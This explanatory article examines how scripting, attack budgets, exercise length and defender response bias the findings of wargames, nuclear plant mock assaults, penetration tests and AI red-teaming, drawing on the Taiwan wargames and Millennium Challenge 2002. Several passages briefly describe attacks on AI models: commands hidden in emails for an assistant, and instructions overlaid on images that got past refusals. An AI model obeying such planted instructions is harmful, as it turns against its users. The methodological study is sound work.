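# How the Design of Red-Team Exercises and Wargames Biases Their Findings

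## What staged attack exercises are and how design can bias them

In a staged attack exercise, someone plays the attacker against a plan, a guarded site, a computer network or an AI system so that the people responsible for the target can learn how it would fare against a real attack. Armed forces, nuclear regulators, companies and AI developers all hold such exercises and act on the results. Those results depend partly on the target, but also on what the organisers decided beforehand about what the attacker may do and spend, when play stops, and how the defender responds.

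### The main kinds

In a wargame, players command forces that exist only on a map or in a computer, whereas real units move in a military exercise. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts*, a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Those human decisions distinguish it from a computer simulation. Some wargames involve several people and last a few hours, while a Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had more than 200 participants. A tabletop exercise usually relies more on discussion. Participants work through a scenario together, look for gaps in their capabilities, and discuss possible remedies.

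A mock assault takes place at the real site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has regularly carried out such assaults, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, a specially trained team stages a commando-style attack while the plant's guards try to keep it away from key equipment. The rules set out a "design basis threat", the adversary that a plant must be able to withstand. The operator gets advance notice, partly for safety, and fields two sets of guards, one to take part in the exercise and one to provide the plant's actual security. The commissioners decided in April 2026 to replace NRC-run inspections by 2028 with observation of exercises that the operators conduct themselves, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September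 10, 2001* (2026) by Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who criticizes the decision.

The usual form for computer networks is the penetration test. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *penetration testing*, assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", try to defeat a system's security features and often launch real attacks on live systems.

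AI red-teaming is the newest kind of staged attack exercise. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. A tester might look for wording that makes a chatbot give instructions its developer forbids, or hide a command in an email that an AI assistant will later summarise. Practice varies widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

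### Red, Blue and control

The names for the parties come from military usage. Red attacks, Blue defends, and control (often "White") runs the exercise and rules on outcomes. Adjudication is the process by which control decides what a move achieves, whether through umpires, written rules or a computer model.

Control's influence on an exercise goes beyond refereeing. In NIST's definition of *White Team*, the referees of a network exercise also help write the rules of engagement and choose the metrics, and they normally conduct the assessment afterwards. In the professional wargames discussed in *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), controllers decide how much to tell players about the results of their moves, and they sometimes also play Red.

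Blue, on the other hand, may be almost absent. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* has Blue defend over a significant period, in a representative setting, under rules that a neutral group monitors. But a penetration test can run with nobody watching for the attack, and in much AI red-teaming the only defence is the model's existing training and filters.

### Four purposes

Organisers stage attacks to train people, to demonstrate a plan, to discover weaknesses or to measure a risk. Writers on wargaming tend to use fewer categories. GAO separates analytic games from educational ones, and an article in Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis. The four-way division matters here because each purpose calls for a different design.

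A training exercise has to give everyone practice, so its organizers have good reason to restart a battle that ends too soon. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) recounts that in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, Red sank the Blue fleet and the umpires refloated it because training objectives remained. This was sensible for training, but it meant the exercise could no longer serve as evidence about whether the fleet would survive.

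Demonstrations carry a similar risk. In an essay appended to Weuve and colleagues' study, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College accepts that a wargame can legitimately introduce a new concept to an audience. But he describes sponsors who do the planning and evaluation beforehand, under controlled conditions, so that participants in the "game" only discuss results already arranged. He judges such events by whether the report covers what happened or only what participants said.

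When an exercise is meant to discover whether attacks can succeed, one success is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of AI red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". The red team should attack where the target looks weakest and keep trying, and nobody needs to count the failures. An exercise meant to measure how often attacks succeed must also count the failures. It usually reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts (or of attacked targets) that count as successes under a stated scoring rule. That rate applies outside the exercise only if the attacks resemble those the target will face.

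Microsoft's AI red team has both searched for weaknesses and measured how often a behaviour occurs, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team tried a variety of techniques on a model that accepts pictures as well as text, and found that malicious instructions laid over an image often worked where the model usually refused a typed request. This showed that the weakness existed, but not how common it was. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, which yields a proportion.

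Results from an exercise designed for one purpose can mislead when used for another. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the mock assaults are meant to find deficiencies that need correcting, so inspectors use the plant's security plans and earlier inspection reports to pick the scenarios most likely to expose them. The share of plants that lose is therefore likely to overstate the chance of success for an attacker without this information, though it may be about right for one with a well-placed insider. Conversely, a low success rate on a fixed set of known attacks is poor evidence about weaknesses that nobody thought to include. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point about safety benchmarks, which test for kinds of harm that people have already defined.

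### How a wargame fails

The study by Weuve and colleagues was a joint effort of the Naval War College and CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy. The team began by recalling games that had gone wrong, but decided that memory alone was too haphazard, so they broke a wargame into its parts and asked how each could fail. They identified ten elements: objectives, scenario, database (the figures on forces and terrain), models (the tables or equations that turn moves into outcomes), rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience.

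They deliberately define success narrowly. A "healthy" game is one that meets its objectives, provided a game can realistically address them, and a "pathology" is the reason a game fails to meet them. Several pathologies concern how design shapes findings. The outcome may be pre-ordained, "intentionally or unintentionally", in which case a player who tries to win breaks the game. The scenario may needlessly leave out realistic options. It may also stop too early in game time for the effects of the players' decisions to appear.

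Rubel adds a practical reason why limited time distorts results. A defence wargame has a fixed length of, say, three days, whereas a chess game lasts until somebody wins or the players draw. When play runs late, the director usually skips a stretch of game time. The umpires must then assume what the players would have decided, so the next round starts from a situation that no player produced. Rubel writes that reports that disclose such distortions are rare or non-existent.

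This list of failures rests on the judgement of experienced practitioners. Weuve and colleagues say their approach is not strictly scientific, and they give no figures for how often each failure occurs, so the list is a better guide to where bias can enter than to how large it is. Their definition of a healthy game also has a gap. They allow that winning support for a doctrine can be a proper objective in the right circumstances, so a game could meet that objective completely, and count as healthy, even if its battle results provided no evidence about whether the doctrine works. They do warn against announcing that a game "validated the concept", but judging how far off such an announcement is requires comparing the result with the claim later based on it, whatever the sponsor originally wanted.

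### Design bias

That comparison is what design bias expresses:

design bias = expected result under the design − quantity claimed

The expected result is the average the organisers would get if they could repeat the exercise many times under the same rules. The quantity claimed is the real-world figure that someone uses the result to support, such as the chance that a particular kind of attacker would get in. If the result is Red's success rate, a positive bias overstates the danger and a negative one understates it. The same formula applies to a win-or-lose verdict if a Red victory counts as 1 and a defeat as 0.

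Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction for AI red-teaming, between the rate that testers observe and the underlying quantity it is meant to estimate. One of their examples shows how adjudication alone can make the two differ. Half of all attacks succeed against each of two AI systems, and an automatic scorer judges 80% of the responses correctly for both. Yet the expected measured success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the scorer wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first system but only 16% on the second, where it also misses more of the successful attacks. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although only the scoring errors differ.

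Bias differs from chance variation, which can make the result of any single exercise too high or too low. Repeating the exercise averages out chance variation but not bias, so many runs of a biased design give a more precise wrong answer.

Design bias also differs from plain error, because it remains even when everyone has carried out the design faithfully and every number is right. Rubel recalls a computer model that credited Blue's tactical aircraft with only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that predated infrared imaging and night-vision goggles and had gone uncorrected through years of updates. Blue's air commanders complained about their results until somebody found it. The mistake pushed outcomes consistently in one direction, as a bias does, but correcting it did not change the game's design.

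An exercise is rigged when someone chooses the design or overrules the outcome to get a particular answer. Unintentional bias can have the same effect on the result, and outsiders often struggle to tell the two apart. Hanson applied the ten elements to Japan's wargames before the Battle of Midway and found that officials twice rejected inconvenient outcomes. He concluded that a genuine test of the plan appears to have been impossible. He also notes that controllers can tilt a game unknowingly, and that umpires are sometimes right to overrule a result, for instance to correct a gross error. He recommends a written record of each intervention and the reason for it, which at least lets later readers recover the original outcome.

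### One network under four designs

Organisers make four design choices in all these kinds of exercise. First, they choose between a scripted exercise and free play. In a scripted exercise, they fix moves, events or outcomes in advance or impose them during play. In free play, each side chooses its own moves within stated rules, and the outcome stays open. Second, they set the attack budget, which is the money, people, skill, information, attempts and computation Red may use. Third, they set the exercise length, which is the time between the first and last permitted move. Fourth, they decide the defensive response, which is what Blue does once an attack begins.

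An invented company network shows how these choices can bias findings. Red emails staff to trick them into giving up a password, and each email has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. Once inside, Red needs five days to reach the customer database. On each of those days, Blue has a 10% chance of noticing Red and expelling it for good. Suppose the claim concerns a criminal gang that would send ten emails on the first morning and stay as long as necessary. The probability that at least one email works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the probability that the gang then goes unnoticed for five days is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Multiplying the two gives a 38% chance of reaching the database. A free-play exercise that reproduced those conditions would have an expected success rate of 38% and no design bias. The table changes one condition at a time.

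| Change to the design | Calculation | Expected success rate | Design bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted entry: control hands Red a working password | 0.9⁵ | 59% | +21 points |
| Small budget: Red may send two emails | (1 − 0.9²) × 0.9⁵ | 11% | −27 points |
| Short exercise: play ends after four days | Red cannot finish | 0% | −38 points |
| No defender: nobody is watching | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% | +27 points |

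The network is the same in every row. A success rate measured over twenty runs of the faithful exercise would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around the true 38%. The four-day exercise would give a success rate of zero every time, however weak the network.

Each of the four choices can bias the result in either direction. A script that ruled out email would reduce Red's success rate to zero, and a budget of thirty emails would raise it to 57%. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example of the effect of repeated tries from AI testing, where an attack with a 1% chance of working per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If Blue knows the date of the exercise and watches three times as closely, with a 30% chance of catching Red each day, Red's success rate drops to 11%, well below what the gang would achieve in an ordinary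 week. Length can also mislead in either direction. Four days is too short to represent a gang that stays until it finishes, but a longer exercise exaggerates the danger from a gang that would give up after a weekend and look for an easier victim.

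## Scripted play, free play and the forms between them

In the company-network example, control scripted one event, giving Red a working password, and otherwise left both sides free to act. Most exercises mix scripting and free play, so the label "scripted" or "free" means little unless the reader knows which parts the organisers fixed.

### Degrees of scripting

Every exercise has at least a fixed starting scenario. Control decides where the forces stand, what each side knows and why they are fighting before the players take over. Even this much scripting can partly determine the result. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran 24 times. In the standard scenario, two American aircraft carriers began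 in exposed positions off Okinawa, where the United States had sent them to deter China. The United States lost two carriers in every run of that scenario. Cancian and colleagues attribute its naval losses partly to the starting position, so the carrier losses are only partly evidence of how carriers would fare in general.

Control can also feed in timed events, often called injects. It might tell a company's staff at ten o'clock that their customer records are for sale online. This gives the staff something to respond to, but it also spares them from having to discover the theft, which they might never have done on their own. An exercise built on such announcements makes a defender that is bad at detection look better than it is. If control instead announces that a break-in has succeeded, without making Red carry it out, the exercise may exaggerate the danger.

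A heavier form of scripting fixes all of Red's moves in advance, so only Blue makes choices. If Red's orders are to attack the front door, Red does so even after Blue has moved every guard there and left the back door unguarded. The exercise then measures how well Blue handles that one attack. Testing an AI model with a fixed set of prompts has the same structure.

At the far end, control fixes the outcome. It either decides beforehand who will win or reverses a result it dislikes, as when umpires refloated the sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002. The final result is then not evidence about the plan, because it would have been the same whether the plan was good or bad.

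### Rigid and free Kriegsspiel

Wargamers have argued about "rigid" and "free" games since the nineteenth century. The terms refer to how closely rules bind the umpire, not to whether play is scripted. In the Kriegsspiel ("wargame") that Georg von Reisswitz, a young Prussian officer, showed to his king in 1824, players wrote orders for imaginary troops and gave them to an umpire. The umpire moved blocks across a map, hid any troops the other side could not see, and worked out casualties with dice and tables. By the 1870s officers were complaining that the rules took too long to learn and restricted the umpire too much, and the army was short of umpires. General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting an experienced umpire decide what happened. His version became known as free Kriegsspiel, and the older one as rigid Kriegsspiel.

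Players chose their own moves in both versions, so both count as free play. Verdy changed the adjudication. The two choices are independent, and an exercise can combine them in any of four ways:

| | Fixed rules decide what a move achieves | An umpire's judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose their moves | Reisswitz's Kriegsspiel; the CSIS Taiwan games | Verdy's free Kriegsspiel; many seminar-style wargames |
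| Control fixes Red's moves | A recorded attack replayed against a network and scored by software | A tabletop exercise in which a facilitator reads out events and judges the replies |

Relying on judgement causes different problems from relying on rules. According to Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, free Kriegsspiel was faster and more interesting, and armies could play it more often, but it depended on having enough umpires with recent combat experience. A poor umpire might use the game to present his own ideas. Cancian and colleagues suspect that a similar problem helps to explain why classified Pentagon games reportedly give China better odds than their own game did. Many of the Pentagon games are seminars in which a control team judges the results, so the results depend heavily on who is on that team. Cancian and colleagues call this explanation an informed guess because the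 details are secret.

Fixed rules treat every run alike, but they also repeat their errors every time. Curry, who has recreated and played many old naval wargames, compares the US Naval War College's 1936 rules and scenarios with the Pacific war that followed. The college expected a decisive battle between big-gun ships, mostly by day, and gave aircraft a minor role. Its rules also lacked the long-range torpedo that Japan introduced that year, because American intelligence did not know about it. Officers could have played Red with complete freedom for years without discovering that weapon, since the rules contained no such move. Curry still considers such wargames useful, but his example shows a limit of free play, which explores only the moves that the adjudication allows.

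### The argument that only free play can test a plan

The argument is that only free play can test a plan for dealing with an enemy, because such a plan is no better than its performance against the moves the enemy will make. The enemy wants the plan to fail and can learn enough about it to see where it is weak, so it will choose the move that the plan handles worst. The planners cannot be expected to name that move, because if they had thought of it they would have dealt with it. A script they write will therefore leave it out, whereas a free player who wants to win will look for it.

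The Taiwan games offer some support for the claim about free players. Taiwan's capital, Taipei, is in the north, along with 46% of the island's battalions. In 21 of the 24 runs, the Chinese team landed in the south, where the defences were lighter, and these landings went better than the few direct attacks on the north. A script that sent the invasion straight at Taipei would have tested the defence where it was strongest.

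The claim about planners is weaker. They sometimes know exactly where a plan is vulnerable but lack the money or authority to fix it. They could then easily write the dangerous move into a script, though they might not want to. McCabe (2016), in *Service Parochialism and the Defense Planning Process*, studied the annual "Title 10" wargames, in which the US armed services explore their future needs, from their 1979 predecessor to 2014. She found that the games moved away from the broad, competitive format of the early years, and argues that this leaves them open to influence by whichever service organises them. Her evidence has gaps, since she obtained no Air Force reports and only some of the Army's. But the mechanism is plausible, because the assumptions behind a service's preferred concept go unchallenged when nobody is trying to beat it.

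Some real enemies will know less about the plan than the inspectors who design mock assaults on nuclear plants. A free player also doesn't always find the most damaging move. According to Cancian and colleagues, a core group of players tends to settle on the strategies it believes are best for each side. Newcomers bring different ideas, most of them worse but a few better. A free-play exercise with one tired Red team might therefore miss a weakness that a well-researched script would have exposed.

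The word "only" is too strong, because a script that contains the worst move tests the plan against that move every time. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that surviving a scripted attack is evidence only about that attack. Anyone who draws a wider conclusion needs some reason to believe that the enemy has nothing better, and the most direct way to get one is to let capable people search for a better attack.

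### An example with three options

Suppose Red has three ways to attack a site, which succeed 10%, 30% and 70% of the time. Control can script the first option, Red can pick one at random, or an informed Red can pick the one most likely to succeed. How much each design biases the result depends on which kind of attacker the result is supposed to represent.

| Red's move | Expected success rate | Bias if the real attacker is informed | Bias if the real attacker picks at random |
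|---|---|---|---|
| Script fixes the first option | 10% | −60 points | −27 points |
| Red picks at random | (10 + 30 + 70) / 3 = 37% | −33 points | 0 |
| Informed Red picks the best | 70% | 0 | +33 points |

More generally, if option *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, an informed Red chooses the option with the largest pᵢ, and no script that draws on the same options can do better. Fixing Red's move can therefore understate the danger from an informed attacker but not overstate it, unless control also gives Red something the attacker would not have, such as the free password.

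Real attackers often fall between the two. If Red identifies the best option with probability q and otherwise picks at random, its expected success rate is 0.70q + 0.37(1 − q), or 53% when q is one half.

Scripted exercises can also mismeasure improvement. Suppose Red has three attacks, which succeed 10%, 30% and 70% of the time, and the defenders discover the strongest one and cut its success rate to 5%. A script that repeats this attack will show a gain of 65 percentage points. The real gain against an informed Red is 40 points, because Red will switch to the attack that works 30% of the time. A script that uses only the 10% attack will show no gain, because the repair doesn't affect that attack.

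### Objections to free play

A single game is only one sample, so its result can mislead. Even the informed Red in the example fails in 30% of games, and an audience that watched one of those failures could conclude that the site was safe. In one game of the Taiwan project, a Chinese player tried to defend China's coastline while invading Taiwan and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Cancian and colleagues write that they would have reached a highly erroneous conclusion if that had been their only game. Further games with other Chinese strategies showed that it was an outlier.

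Organisers also cannot hold players constant, because new players bring different habits and the same players learn from the previous game. Among the Taiwan runs under assumptions that favoured China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774. Cancian and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to strategy. Some American teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and lost huge numbers of them, while others held back. Average losses in these runs were only 214 aircraft higher than in the standard scenario, so the choice of players could easily hide the effect of the assumptions.

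A free game may never reach the event the organisers want to study. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 115 teams through an international crisis to learn what might lead them to use nuclear weapons. No team used them in the opening scenario. Teams used them only in a second scenario, in which the organisers had escalated the crisis to a full invasion.

Free games are hard to compare. If Red attacks by sea in one game and by air in the next, the results may differ because of that choice rather than because of the new radar that the organisers installed in between. Cancian and colleagues give the example of two runs in which the organisers change only the assumed competence of Taiwan's ground forces. If one team fires its missiles as fast as it can and the other saves them, it would be a mistake to conclude that better infantry changes how many missiles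 a side uses.

Repeating a game answers the objection about single samples, but it takes more resources. It also helps with differences between players if there are enough players and the organisers assign them at random. The other two objections are reasons to script at least part of the game.

### The case for scripts

The case for scripting is very strong in training. A company may want its staff to practise restoring a stolen or damaged database. In free play, Red may never reach the database, and the staff would have nothing to restore. With a script, every trainee faces the same problem while an instructor is watching. The instructor can repeat the problem until the trainees get it right, and can raise the difficulty in steps.

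Fixed Red moves have also helped to produce new tactics. Curry describes the games that the Royal Navy's Western Approaches command ran from 1942 to 1945 to help convoys survive German submarines. Using reports from escort ships, the staff re-enacted recent attacks on the floor of a room, deduced where the submarines could have been, and worked out which response gave the escorts the best chance of catching them. They taught the new tactics to escort commanders and revised the games based on experience at sea. The fixed moves suited this purpose because they came from real German attacks, and the tactics were meant to counter the kind of attack the Germans were still making. The staff also needed a steady supply of new reports, because a script based on old attacks becomes outdated once the enemy changes its methods.

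Scripts are also useful for comparisons, because a bias that shifts both results equally does not change the difference between them. Suppose the true success rates of attacks against two defences are 40% and 20%, and an unrealistic script lowers both by 15 points. The exercise would report 25% and 5%, which are both wrong but still 20 points apart. A free-play comparison might have no bias but need far more runs to detect that difference, because each Red team would add its own variation.

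The script's effects do not cancel out when they are stronger on one side of the comparison than the other. This is a serious risk when organisers compare defences, because one may happen to suit the scripted attack, or its designers may have prepared for it. The risk is smaller when organisers compare how people decide with different information, because nobody has had a chance to tune a defence to the script.

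### Varying one condition across many groups

Experimental wargames use that second kind of comparison. In one series that Cancian and colleagues cite, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg varied whether the aircraft an enemy shot down was a drone or had a pilot, and recorded how the discussion changed. Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger example, the International Crisis War Game, with 580 players at eleven locations, including one online.

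Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power, Our State, in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit let the team break into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching, while a vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to them. The players discussed the crisis freely and wrote a response plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

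No one played Other State, and its moves were the same for every team. Nobody adjudicated what the teams' plans would have achieved. Regardless of what a team had done in the first scenario, the second began with Other State's invasion. Schneider and colleagues designed the game this way so they could compare teams directly.

In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. None of the teams without an exploit did. Many theorists had expected the vulnerability to be the dangerous condition, reasoning that leaders who fear losing control of their weapons may use them early. But players whose teams had only the vulnerability often said that it made them more cautious. Some teams did respond to the vulnerability in a different worrying way, by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch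 or by automating the decision.

These percentages are based on small numbers of teams. Nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit. About half of all teams had an exploit, so if it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is roughly 0.5⁹, or 1 in 500. The link between having an exploit and using nuclear weapons is therefore unlikely to be due to random assignment alone. But the gap between 21% and 11% comes down to a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

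Schneider and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, arguing that the exploit encouraged teams to attack the other side's nuclear forces. But the briefing stated that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so a team that relied on it was partly trusting what control had said. The researchers chose this wording to see whether even a very powerful cyber weapon would matter. They acknowledge that a real one would probably be less effective, so 21% is a poor estimate of what real governments would do. Still, the wording alone cannot explain why teams reacted very differently to the vulnerability briefing, which described the neighbour's chances in almost identical words.

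The absence of a live opponent is a larger limitation. No team watched its command system fail or had to guess within minutes whether a failure was an attack. The game is therefore good evidence of what people plan to do after reading a briefing, but weaker evidence of what they would do as the weapon took effect. A later series, Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, introduced fixed adjudication, which can give players some consequences to react to while keeping their situations comparable.

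### Repeating free play under different assumptions

CSIS kept the live opponent and varied the assumptions instead. In its Taiwan games, set in 2026, one team commanded China's forces and another commanded those defending Taiwan. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. Both sides chose their own strategies, but the control team fixed the political conditions beforehand, including China's decision to invade, the date the United States joined the war and whether Japan allowed US forces to fight from Japanese bases.

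Adjudication followed written rules, much as in Reisswitz's game. When 25 supersonic missiles flew at a group of ships, the staff rolled a twenty-sided die to determine the damage. A roll of 1 to 6 meant no hits, and a 20 meant the whole group was destroyed. Cancian and colleagues built the table from weapons data and past battles. They assumed, for example, that an interceptor stops an incoming missile 70% of the time and that ships fire two at each missile, which gives a 1 − 0.3², or 91%, chance of stopping it.

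With other defences included, about 7% of supersonic missiles got through. In real attacks on alert ships that were defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. The team therefore tried a variant in which 25% hit. The change applied to both sides but hurt China more, because China had far more ships within reach.

The "base case" gave each uncertain assumption its most likely value. The team had identified 25 of these assumptions, and even two values for each would produce 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, scenarios. They ran the base case three times and spent most of the remaining runs on changes that favoured China. All of these "pessimistic" runs assumed that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, could not hit moving ships, and most added other handicaps, such as a late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response. The table gives the average losses.

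| Assumptions | Result for China | US aircraft lost | US and Japanese ships lost | Chinese ships lost | Territory China held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Two defeats, one stalemate | 270 | 43 | 138 | 2,600 km² |
| Pessimistic | Three defeats, otherwise stalemate | 484 | 28 | 113 | 6,240 km² |
| Optimistic | Defeat | 200 | 24 | 129 | 780 km² |
| Taiwan fights alone | Victory | None | None | 34 | 36,000 km² (the whole island) |

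Some of these figures are inconsistent. The appendix lists 18 pessimistic runs and one optimistic run, while the results chapter gives 19 and two, which would bring the total to 26. Average American aircraft losses in the base case are 270 in one place and 283 in another. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main pattern.

The United States lost more aircraft under pessimistic assumptions, mainly because the war lasted longer and more aircraft arrived and were destroyed on the ground. But the United States and Japan lost fewer ships, partly because their commanders saw how dangerous the sea was and kept their ships away. A script with fixed ship movements would not have shown that reaction.

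After China failed to win any of the pessimistic runs, the team looked for conditions under which it could win despite American intervention, and called the resulting scenario "Ragnarok". Japan stayed neutral and closed its bases to American combat operations, and the JASSM-ER missile again could not hit ships. China won, and the United States lost four carriers. Removing the missile's anti-ship role had never been enough for China to win in the earlier runs, which suggests that losing the Japanese bases made the difference. But CSIS played Ragnarok only once, and Cancian and colleagues do not claim to have isolated causes as an experiment would.

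The headline finding is that the defenders defeated the invasion in most scenarios. By the appendix's count, however, only six of the 24 runs ended in a clear Chinese defeat and two in a Chinese victory. The other 16 were stalemates when play stopped. The staff judged which way each stalemate was heading, and they judged more to be going against China than in its favour. The conclusion that an invasion would probably fail therefore depends on the staff's judgement about the months after play stopped as well as on the dice tables.

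The organisers chose how often to play each scenario, so it would also be wrong to read two Chinese victories in 24 runs as an 8% chance of success. Five more runs of Ragnarok might have produced five more victories. The games are more informative about the conditions for success. China did not win a single run in which Taiwan resisted, the United States intervened and American aircraft could fight from Japan, even though different players tried different strategies and many other assumptions favoured China.

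CSIS has since used repeated wargames to study a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. For *Lights Out?*, published in July 2025, it ran 26 games under a wide variety of scenarios. It concluded that a blockade would not be an easy or low-risk option for China, because the pressure to escalate would be hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

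## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the rules that constrained Red

Millennium Challenge 2002 began with much the same division of labour as the CSIS games. The US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, wrote the scenario and let Red choose its moves. Over the following weeks, the exercise's controllers made more and more of those choices themselves, and by the end they were scripting where Red's commander would be when Blue killed him.

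Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played that commander. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), is dated 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified records, the Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, in response to a request made eleven years earlier. General William Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who ran its experiments, gave their side to reporters in September 2002, as transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002).

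### What the command set out to assess

The exercise lasted just over three weeks, cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Real troops moved on training ranges while other participants commanded simulated forces in 42 linked computer models. The scenario was set in 2007. Red was a rogue general who held the south of an unstable Middle Eastern country, had chemical weapons and worked with terrorist groups.

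According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. Four newer ideas were meant to make such operations possible:

- a standing headquarters team of 55 specialists that a commander could borrow in a crisis
- an "operational net assessment", which pooled intelligence about an enemy's whole society to predict how it would respond to each action
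- "effects-based operations", in which commanders combined military and other pressure according to the effect they wanted on the enemy
- a coordination group that linked the commander with civilian agencies

Garamone (2002) reported in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* that, before play began, Kernan expected some of the things under test to fail but most to work. Congress and the Defense Department were going to use the data to judge how well the armed forces were modernising. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not list abandoning it.

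Kernan had also called the exercise "free play", and in September he told reporters that he wished he hadn't. He said Red had been free-thinking, but no exercise is without constraints. Van Riper judged the exercise more strictly, by whether it had a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who "could win".

### The first restrictions

Blue's ships and advance forces were already in the Gulf when play began. Seventeen days of simulated time had passed since the command's earlier planning stage. Red had planned to use those days to lay mines and fire missiles at American ships from unmarked merchant vessels, but Control forbade both because Blue's staff could not revise its orders during the gap. Kernan had said the exercise would test whether American forces could secure access to the region, but because Blue started inside the Gulf, the exercise did not test its entry.

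Control then declared the hours from nine at night to nine in the morning "non-experimental" because it had too few people to enter and answer Blue's moves around the clock. Red could respond to Blue during those hours but could not start a significant attack. Control revised the rules twice in the first week. Under the 29 July version, Red would not initiate combat on land at night, but Blue might.

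Blue also had weapons that would not have existed in 2007, when the scenario was set. Red's staff had to document every capability they asked for, while Blue received several systems that were still in development. One was a new version of the Standard Missile, a ship-launched interceptor, whose first 50 rounds were due in 2008. Van Riper counted 117 Standard Missiles fired at Red's ballistic missiles, 67 more than Blue could have had even if that first batch had arrived a year early. Red was also limited to launching its ballistic missiles in set windows and with advance notice, because the simulation was tied to real-world systems.

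### The strike of 27 July

Blue had given Red until 10 a.m. on 27 July to meet eight demands. Red's two attempts to open talks had failed, and a second group of American amphibious ships was entering the Gulf. Van Riper decided to strike first, with aircraft, ships and missiles arriving together. To keep Blue from overhearing the plan, he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio to clear aircraft for take-off.

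The simulated attack wrecked the Blue fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the missile hits and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. Control ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and returned several ships that he had judged out of action to full operation. The "refloating" for which the exercise became known was thus partly a revised damage count. According to Van Riper, control worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. He adds that control's rulings continued to differ from the models' results throughout the exercise, for air and land forces as well.

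The original losses are not a sound measure of the fleet's vulnerability either. Kernan explained that the real ships taking part in the landings had to stay in training lanes near the American coast. The software moved their simulated counterparts to match, so a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon was within sight of Red's shore. The ships' automatic defences were also partly switched off, because in the simulation they kept firing at civilian traffic. Both faults helped Red. Van Riper reports that the naval officer tried to correct the result by removing every hit by an air-launched missile, which Blue's interceptors had been unable to engage, and that this reduced the losses by one cruiser. But the correction did not change the ships' positions and covered only one kind of missile.

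### Control takes over Red

On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending operational instructions to Red's chief of staff. Blue had not yet weakened Red enough to land troops, and the live landings had a fixed date. One message that day told some of Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. If the strikes had not cleared the way for the transports by three the next morning, exercise control would switch off the remaining units by five, so the transports would get through whatever Blue's pilots achieved. A later message described adjusting the number of Red troops at Blue's objectives to produce suitable force ratios.

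Claims about air power from this exercise therefore need particular care. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general who commanded Blue's air and space forces says stealth aircraft managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. Some of that success may predate 29 July. But strikes on radars that control had ordered Red to reveal are not evidence that stealth aircraft could find and destroy radars whose crews were trying to survive.

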